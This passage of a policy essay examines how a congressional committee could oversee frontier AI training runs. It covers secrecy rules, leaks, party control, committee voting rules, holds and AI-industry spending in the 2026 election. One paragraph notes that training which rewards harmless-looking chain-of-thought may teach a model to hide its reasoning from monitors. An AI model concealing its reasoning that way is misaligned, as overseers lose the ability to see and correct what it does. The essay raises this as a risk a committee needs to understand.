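People also differ greatly in how likely they are to leak. If one of the eight had an 8 per cent chance of leaking and the others had none, the total risk would hardly change, but excluding that person would remove it. An agency can sometimes do this with its own staff, but it cannot choose who is Speaker of the House.

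### What the rules let members say

Members of Congress do not need an ordinary security clearance, because their access comes with their office. Representatives swear an oath not to disclose classified information, but senators do not, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Protection of Classified Information by Congress* (2026). Staff generally need clearances and must sign non-disclosure agreements. A representative can have two cleared personal aides, but those aides cannot access Sensitive Compartmented Information, which includes much of the most secret intelligence. If the government put a training plan in that category, a representative who wanted help reading it would need an adviser from a committee's staff.

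A 2022 bill would have required members to hold clearances for this material themselves. First Branch Forecast's *The Executive Strikes Back* (2022) objected that the executive carries out the background checks and could therefore decide which legislators oversee it. An AI law that let the Commerce Department or a company approve who reads such material would have the same problem.

The Constitution's Speech or Debate Clause also protects members who reveal secrets in the course of their legislative work. Members "shall not be questioned in any other Place" for what they say in either house. In June 1971 Senator Mike Gravel, an Alaska Democrat, read aloud from the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, at a meeting of a subcommittee he chaired. The Supreme Court held in 1972 that the clause protected Gravel and his aide for what they did at the meeting, but not for arranging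 to have a private publisher print the papers. A member who read a company's training plan into the record would therefore be safe from prosecution or a lawsuit, but might not be safe if they gave the same plan to a reporter by phone.

The House or Senate can still punish the member. Each chamber has an ethics committee that can investigate leaks, and each can censure a member by majority vote or expel one by a two-thirds vote.

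The intelligence committees of both houses can also lawfully release classified information by voting that disclosure is in the public interest, as the Congressional Research Service (2013) explains. If the President objects, the full house can decide whether to release it. The House Intelligence Committee used this procedure in 2018 for a Republican memo criticising the surveillance of a former Trump campaign adviser. Trump approved the release, so the House did not have to vote. Just Security criticised the White House for implying that Congress needed that approval, and argued that under the Constitution either house can publish over the President's objection.

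A new law would need similar rules for a company's trade secrets. It might, for example, give the company five days to object before a committee published anything.

### What a committee needs to see

A thief would most want a model's weights (its trained parameters), because anyone who has them can run the model without paying to train it. A new model's weights do not exist before its training run starts, and a committee would have no use for them afterwards, because its members could not learn anything by reading billions of numbers.

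The company's training methods are the next most valuable secret. If methods improve about threefold a year, as Epoch AI estimates, a rival that stole a year's progress could train an equally good model with about a third of the computation. A committee could decide most questions without seeing these methods.

| Question | What the committee needs | What can stay with the company |
|---|---|---|
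| How large is the run? | Planned operations, number of chips, dates | Chip layout and network design |
| What is it for? | Intended abilities and users | Detailed product plans |
| What might go wrong? | Safety results from earlier and smaller models, and the results that would stop the run | Instructions for a weapon or cyberattack that a model produced in testing |
| Could someone steal the model? | An independent tester's verdict and the number of serious faults still open | Passwords, network maps and descriptions of those faults |
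| Could the training itself cause a problem? | Answers to specific questions about the methods | Code, training data and the weights |

Congress accepted a similar division in 1991. According to the Congressional Research Service, the report on that year's intelligence law noted that the intelligence committees do not routinely need the operational details of military deployments.

The last row of the table is the hardest to apply, because a method can be both valuable and dangerous. Some companies monitor a model by reading the reasoning it writes before it answers. If training rewards reasoning that looks harmless, the model may learn to hide what it is doing. A committee would need to know whether a company trains its models this way, and a yes or no might not be enough if the company had found a way to reduce this risk. An independent expert could inspect the code on the company's premises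 and report to the committee without taking a copy.

Members would have to trust that expert, who might miss something or hope to work for the company later. A notice law could guarantee each party its own expert, and the two could then disagree in writing.

Even the information on the left-hand side of the table is of some use to outsiders. A rival could use the dates to time its own release, and a hostile government could learn which safety tests a model had failed. These harms are real but much smaller than the loss of a model or a soldier's life. They also shrink as the information becomes public. A frontier data centre is too large to hide, and companies publish many test results when they release a model.

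A surprise order to halt an illegal run would justify more secrecy, much as the German court accepted secrecy for bond purchases. A military training run might too, for instance if its purpose revealed a weakness in another country's defences.

### When disclosure is the safeguard

When the secret is an abuse of power, secrecy protects the people responsible. The argument so far has overlooked this by treating every leak as harmful. Clark (2010) argues in *A New Era of Openness?* that the Justice Department's legal memos defending torture and warrantless surveillance were so plainly inadequate that they survived only because so few people could read them.

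Leaks have also helped Congress get information it had a right to ask for. In 2013 someone leaked to the press a Justice Department paper on killing American citizens abroad who had joined al-Qaeda. The White House then let the intelligence committees see two classified legal memos that it had been withholding, and its press secretary acknowledged the decision's connection to the leak (Federation of American Scientists' *Leak of White Paper Boosts Intelligence Oversight*).

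In 1995 Representative Robert Torricelli, a New Jersey Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, revealed that a Guatemalan colonel on the CIA's payroll had links to the killings of an American innkeeper and a captured rebel. The House ethics committee did not punish him. Secrecy can also be a mistake when a plan is merely unwise. President Kennedy persuaded the *New York Times* to hold back what it knew about the 1961 invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs. According to a former *Times* editor cited by Bauder, Kennedy later regretted this because publication might have prevented the disaster.

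These cases do not justify leaks in general. Pozen finds that the vast majority of leakers have no interest in reporting wrongdoing. Officials leak to win policy fights, settle grudges or feel important, and legislators presumably do the same. A member might reveal a training plan to help a company in their own state, while presenting the leak as a warning to the public.

However, a company or administration hiding a failed safety test would use the same arguments for secrecy as one protecting a real trade secret. In June 2025 the leaked assessment contradicted the President's public account of the strikes, and Senator Richard Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, thought embarrassment explained the new limits. An AI law could therefore prohibit withholding safety results to avoid embarrassment, and require a written reason for each item withheld.

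If a committee found that officials had hidden a dangerous result, it could vote to publish the result, but a presidential objection and a vote of the full house might take weeks, and a frontier run could be well advanced by then. A single member could instead read the result aloud in the chamber that afternoon and face discipline from colleagues later.

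## Control by one party or by the industry

A legislator's willingness to stop a dangerous training run may depend on which party's President approved it. In 2006 the law professors Daryl Levinson and Richard Pildes argued in "Separation of Parties, Not Powers" that American politicians compete mainly as members of parties, and only weakly as members of Congress or the executive. If they are right, a committee with a veto over AI training would check a President from the opposing party but protect one from its majority's party. AI companies would also have fewer people to win over if the committee were small.

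### Parties and branches

James Madison expected each branch of government to defend its own powers against the others. NYU Law's *Legal Paper Makes Waves* summarises why Levinson and Pildes think this rarely happens. The framers did not foresee that parties would unite politicians across the branches. When one party holds both Congress and the presidency, its legislators share the President's aims and have little reason to weaken him. One party has controlled both more often than not since 1832. Courts cannot be expected to check the President in Congress's place, because judges generally uphold a President's action if Congress authorised it or quietly accepted it.

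New America's *There is no separation of powers without divided government* takes the same view of the first Trump administration, and notes that even on the Supreme Court, mainly the liberal justices challenged Trump.

Recent elections suggest that the check is weakest when a new President takes office. The presidency has changed party six times since 1993, and each time the new President's party also controlled both houses of Congress, although in 2001 and 2021 its control of the Senate depended on the Vice President's vote. One party held the presidency and both houses for a little more than 12 of the 26 years to January 2027.

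Legislators do sometimes try to limit a president of their own party. In 2017 a Republican Congress limited President Trump's power to lift sanctions on Russia, by 98 votes to 2 in the Senate and 419 to 3 in the House. House Democrats tried to stop President Obama from choosing whom to brief in 2009, and a Republican-led committee backed the chip export bill by 42 to 2 in January 2026. The law professor Cass Sunstein, quoted by NYU Law, thought the argument might be overstated in places, and pointed to Arlen Specter, a Republican committee chairman who tried, with little success, to protect Congress's powers under President George W. Bush.

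The Constitutionalist's *Separation of Powers?* (2021) objects on principle that members should defend Congress as an institution, and treats their failure to do so as a breakdown of the system. That may well be right, but a law on AI training has to work given how members currently behave.

Most of these exceptions concern foreign policy, where many members hold firm views of their own. AI currently looks similar, since Republicans and Democrats have jointly sponsored several of the strictest bills. This could change quickly if a President made one company's model a personal project.

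### The House Intelligence Committee

The House Intelligence Committee shows how party politics can affect a body that handles secrets. In January 2018 it had 13 Republicans and nine Democrats, and the Republicans also held the White House. The committee voted along party lines to release a memo from its chairman, Devin Nunes. The memo accused the FBI and the Justice Department of misleading the court that had approved surveillance of Carter Page, a former Trump campaign adviser. The majority refused to release the Democrats' reply alongside the memo.

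The FBI said it had "grave concerns" about what the memo left out, but Trump released it in full on 2 February. The committee then voted unanimously to release the Democratic reply. Trump blocked that version, and a redacted one came out on 24 February.

Nunes was partly right about the surveillance. In December 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors and omissions in the applications to the court. He also found that the FBI had sufficient reason to open its investigation, and he found no documentary evidence that political bias had influenced that decision. The committee had access to much of the evidence nearly two years earlier and produced two partisan accounts of it. An AI committee could do the same with a set of safety tests, and outsiders would be unable to check either account.

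The Speaker appoints the committee's members, including its chair, and can replace them. On 15 January 2025, five days before Trump returned to office, Speaker Mike Johnson removed the Republican chairman, Mike Turner of Ohio, a supporter of aid to Ukraine. Turner told CBS that Johnson had cited "concerns from Mar-a-Lago", Trump's home in Florida. Johnson denied that the decision was Trump's and said the committee needed a fresh start. He gave the post to Rick Crawford of Arkansas.

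Whichever account is right, the Speaker replaced the committee's chair, who is also a member of the Gang of Eight, without a committee vote. A chair who held up a training run that the President wanted could lose the job just as quickly if the Speaker was allied with the White House.

The Senate Intelligence Committee has often been less partisan. Its founding resolution gives the majority only one more seat than the minority and makes a minority member vice chair. In 2020, under a Republican majority, the committee approved the last volume of its report on Russian interference in the 2016 election by 14 to 1. Republicans on the House Intelligence Committee had adopted their own report on the interference in a party-line vote in 2018. The Senate committee's rules probably helped, but senators also serve six-year terms and can act more independently.

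### The Congress elected in November 2026

Democrats had 220 House seats and 53 Senate seats, including two independents, at 1.33 a.m. the day after the election, with more races still to call, according to Newsroom America's *Democrats Win House and Senate, Handing Trump a Congressional Check* (2026). CBS News' *Democrats retake House majority after 4 years* (2026) predicts a clash with the administration over oversight. On Levinson and Pildes's theory, these are the best conditions for a committee meant to watch the executive.

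Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, proposes a bipartisan committee of both houses on AI safety, modelled on the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026). Two House Democrats and a Republican are also starting a caucus on AI safety, which will have no formal powers.

However, the new majority could not override a President on its own. On the election-night count, Democrats would need 70 more votes in the House and 14 more in the Senate to stop a training run under a disapproval rule. An approval rule would let them block a run by doing nothing, but Congress would first have to enact that rule over Trump's likely veto.

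In general, Congress most wants a share in a decision when the other party holds the presidency, which is also when the President has most reason to refuse it. Congress could get around this by passing the law in 2027 and having it take effect in January 2029. Neither party knows who will be President then, so both would have some reason to accept a rule they could tolerate in opposition. The delay would allow two more years of training runs without the rule.

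Under divided government, a Democratic committee might reject a sound government training run because Trump would take the credit for the resulting model.

### Majorities, ties and who benefits

Under *Chadha*, a committee of the US Congress could not block a permit on its own, so its voting rule would mainly affect whether an approval resolution reached the floor. In a country without that restriction, the voting rule could determine whether the developer got the permit.

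On a committee of 19 that splits 10 to 9 and decides by majority, the larger party can approve or refuse any training run without any votes from the other party. One member of the larger party can change the result by switching sides, which gives a lobbyist or a President a strong reason to win that member over.

The Gang of Eight always has four members from each party, so the effect of a five-vote requirement depends on whether the votes are needed to approve a training run or to block it. Either party can block a run that needs five approvals, but if blocking a run takes five votes, either party can let it proceed.

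Suppose each party votes as a bloc and decides independently. The President's party approves a sound training run 95 per cent of the time, and the opposition approves it 80 per cent of the time. If the run is abusive, perhaps meant to build a model for spying on the President's critics, the President's party approves it 90 per cent of the time and the opposition 10 per cent. These figures are invented to show how the rules compare.

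| Rule | Sound run goes ahead | Abusive run goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 10 of 19 to approve, President's party has ten seats | 95 per cent | 90 per cent |
| 10 of 19 to approve, opposition has ten seats | 80 per cent | 10 per cent |
| 5 of 8 to approve, parties equal | 76 per cent | 9 per cent |
| 5 of 8 to block, parties equal | 99 per cent | 91 per cent |

Requiring five approvals protects almost as well as a committee run by the opposition, whichever party won the last election. But it also stops nearly a quarter of the sound runs. Requiring five votes to block offers almost no protection against a power grab, because the President's party can always supply the four votes needed to let the run proceed.

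A two-thirds rule on the larger committee works much like requiring five approvals out of eight. Approval takes 13 votes, so a party with ten seats needs three from the other party. But seven members can block a training run, and they might come from a faction of either party.

Dividing seats equally between the parties can keep a body from acting. One example is the Federal Election Commission, which enforces campaign finance law. No party may hold more than three of its six seats, and most important decisions need four votes. When the commissioners split evenly on a complaint, the case usually ends without a penalty. A tied committee vote on AI training would likewise let the developer proceed unless the law required the committee's approval.

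### Holding a run for ransom

Members can also use a veto to get something unrelated to the decision. The Senate normally approves senior military promotions in large batches, which requires the consent of every senator. In 2023 Senator Tommy Tuberville, an Alabama Republican, withheld his consent for about ten months, although he had no complaint about most of the officers. He was objecting to the Pentagon's policy of paying travel costs for troops who had to leave their state for an abortion.

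The Senate could have voted on the officers one at a time, as it did for a few of the most senior posts, but voting on all of them that way would have taken hundreds of hours. By November a Senate committee had approved a temporary rule change to get around the senator's holds, and several Republicans had criticized him on the floor. On 5 December he gave up most of his holds, although the Pentagon had not changed its policy, and the Senate approved about 425 promotions that day.

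Tuberville lost, but he imposed long delays and suffered little for it. An AI company might be an easier target than the Pentagon, because it would lose about $7.8 million a day with 100,000 chips idle and would have no principle at stake. A committee chair might ask for a data centre in their state, or for changes to how a chatbot answers questions about their party. If a donation to a friendly political group arrived soon afterwards, prosecutors would struggle to prove that anyone had asked for it.

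Bargaining over a permit is an abuse when the demand has nothing to do with the risk of the run. But a chair who held up a run until the company let inspectors read its training code would be using Tuberville's tactic for a good purpose.

### Favouring one company

A committee could favour one AI company without rejecting its rivals, by scheduling that company's hearing first and sending the others another round of questions. On the same figures, two extra months of waiting would cost a rival about $470 million in idle chips, and the rival might also lose its lead.

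The committee could also favour one company through general rules. Suppose the favoured company plans a run of 9 × 10²⁵ operations and its rival plans one of 2 × 10²⁶. A permit threshold of 10²⁶ would cover only the rival. A required safety test could have a similar effect if the favoured company had helped write it and already passed.

Critics of regulation often warn that large companies will use it to keep out small ones. *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants* (Carney, 2026) goes further, arguing that big business doesn't need to capture regulation because it originates the rules itself. This worry is serious for rules that cover every developer, but less convincing for a high compute threshold. At the chip prices given two paragraphs earlier, a run of 10²⁶ operations costs about $235 million in rent alone, so a newcomer that could afford one could also afford the lawyers. The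 committee is more likely to harm a large company whose political ties it dislikes.

### What AI companies spent in 2026

The AI industry became a major political donor in this election. Its companies, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to super PACs and other political groups before the vote, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026). A super PAC can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it does not coordinate with a candidate. AI super PACs spent $79 million on races for 68 House and Senate seats, according to a tracker run by the writer Molly White and cited in Stan's *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026).

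Two networks did most of this spending. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is among its other large donors. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave Public First $1 million, and that Anthropic gave millions to a linked non-profit on condition that the money not be spent on elections.

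Their biggest fight was over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the state's AI safety law and ran for Congress. According to Stan, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost the June primary to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

The industry's spending also had poor results in November. Leading the Future's affiliates spent $4.8 million on the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost to a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) puts the combined spending of AI and cryptocurrency super PACs at $250 million and finds that most of their spending on competitive races supported losing candidates. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) credits voters' anger over data centres with helping the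 Democrats.

Lobbying, which continues between elections, may matter more to a committee. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (POGO, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying from July to September, 61 per cent more than a year earlier. They have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it this year. Meta alone spent $5.9 million in the same three months, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026). Google spent about $6.5 million and Microsoft about $5 million in the first half of the year, according to a Financial Times report relayed in digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*.

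### Whether the money would sway a committee

Thomas Massie, a departing Republican congressman from Kentucky, thinks the industry has already won. He wrote that technology executives draft the laws that regulate them and fund the politicians who pass those laws. "I don't think Congress will ever bite the hand that feeds it," he said, Newsweek reported.

Voters elected many of the candidates that AI money opposed, which is some evidence against his view. In a poll cited by Newsweek, 91 per cent of Americans wanted safety guardrails for AI. The industry is also split, so it is hard to accept one campaigner's claim, quoted by POGO, that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation".

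But elections to Congress as a whole are a poor guide to how much influence money could have on a committee. The super PACs spent an average of about $1.2 million on each seat they entered. Leading the Future finished the election with just over $20 million, enough to spend about $1 million on every member of a 19-seat committee. If the committee were split 10 to 9, it might need to persuade only one member. Much of its general election money also went to candidates in safe seats, who tend to stay in Congress for a long time and often become committee chairs.

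Because the industry is split, a member who won with Public First's help might have to judge an OpenAI run, and one who won with Leading the Future's help might have to judge an Anthropic run. Congress could make members step aside in such cases. But super PACs can support a candidate without the candidate's permission, so a company could disqualify a hostile member by paying for advertisements that praised them.

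### Learning about AI from AI companies

Companies can also influence a committee by knowing more than it does. They design the training runs, carry out most of the tests and employ most of the people who understand the results. The atomic energy committee became an advocate for its technology before there was much of an industry to lobby it, so members can lose their independence without taking any money.

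Hiring experts would cost little by the industry's standards. Salaries of $500,000 for twenty specialists would total $10 million a year, compared with about $18 million that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent on lobbying in the first nine months of 2026. The salaries would embarrass Congress, since they are nearly three times what its members earn. Lower-paid staff might learn the subject at public expense and then leave for a developer.

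The Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the cost of bills for both parties, is a reasonable example to follow. A similar office for AI could give every member the same technical assessment before a vote. It would need its own access to AI models and computing power. It would also need to bar its staff from joining a frontier developer for perhaps two years after leaving, although this would put off some good applicants.

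### Which safeguards would help

Giving both parties equal seats would do the most to stop one party from controlling a committee. The House Ethics Committee, which investigates members' conduct, has five members from each party and a non-partisan staff. In November 2024 it split along party lines over whether to publish its report on Matt Gaetz, Trump's first choice for Attorney General. Susan Wild, its senior Democrat, said members often crossed party lines but that none had that day. The committee published the report a month later, after Gaetz had withdrawn. Equal seats did not prevent partisanship, but neither party had the votes to close the matter for good. Equal seats would not help if both parties were equally keen on a reckless training run.

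An opposition chair would help the committee get information more than it would affect the final decision. Levinson and Pildes suggest that when one party controls the whole government, the minority party should have powers such as the subpoena. Britain reserves the chair of the House of Commons' Public Accounts Committee, which examines government spending, for an opposition member. In Germany the largest opposition party chairs the Budget Committee by custom, but in 2025 that party was the far-right AfD, and the other parties voted down its candidate. A statute would therefore be safer than a custom. It should let the chair call witnesses and demand documents, but guarantee a vote by a fixed date so that the chair can't veto training alone by delaying the vote.

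Publishing votes would let voters see who had approved a training run that went wrong, but it would also let donors and the President see who had refused one, a drawback that supporters of publication tend to overlook. A secret ballot would protect members from pressure by all three, but would make it easier to sell a vote unnoticed. Publication still seems the better choice, along with each member's reasons and the number of days each company waited, so that any pattern of favouritism in the waiting times would be visible.

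Fixed criteria for refusal most directly address bargaining like Tuberville's. The law could list the acceptable grounds, such as a failed safety test, an unrepaired security fault or false information in the application. A committee that refused would have to name one of these grounds and cite its evidence, so it could not refuse because of a dispute over abortion or because a data centre went to another state.

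In the United States, such a list would bind a regulator much more firmly than it would bind Congress, because a court can overturn a refusal by the Commerce Secretary that ignores the statute but will not order a senator to vote for a resolution. The committee's main job would then be to check whether the Secretary had applied the criteria honestly to the White House's friends and enemies alike.

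A list can also miss dangers that nobody foresaw when Congress wrote it. Adding "any other serious risk" would cover these but also restore most of the room for bargaining. A country whose constitution allows a committee veto could let the committee block a run on an unlisted ground for only 30 days. The run would then go ahead unless the full chamber voted to stop it.
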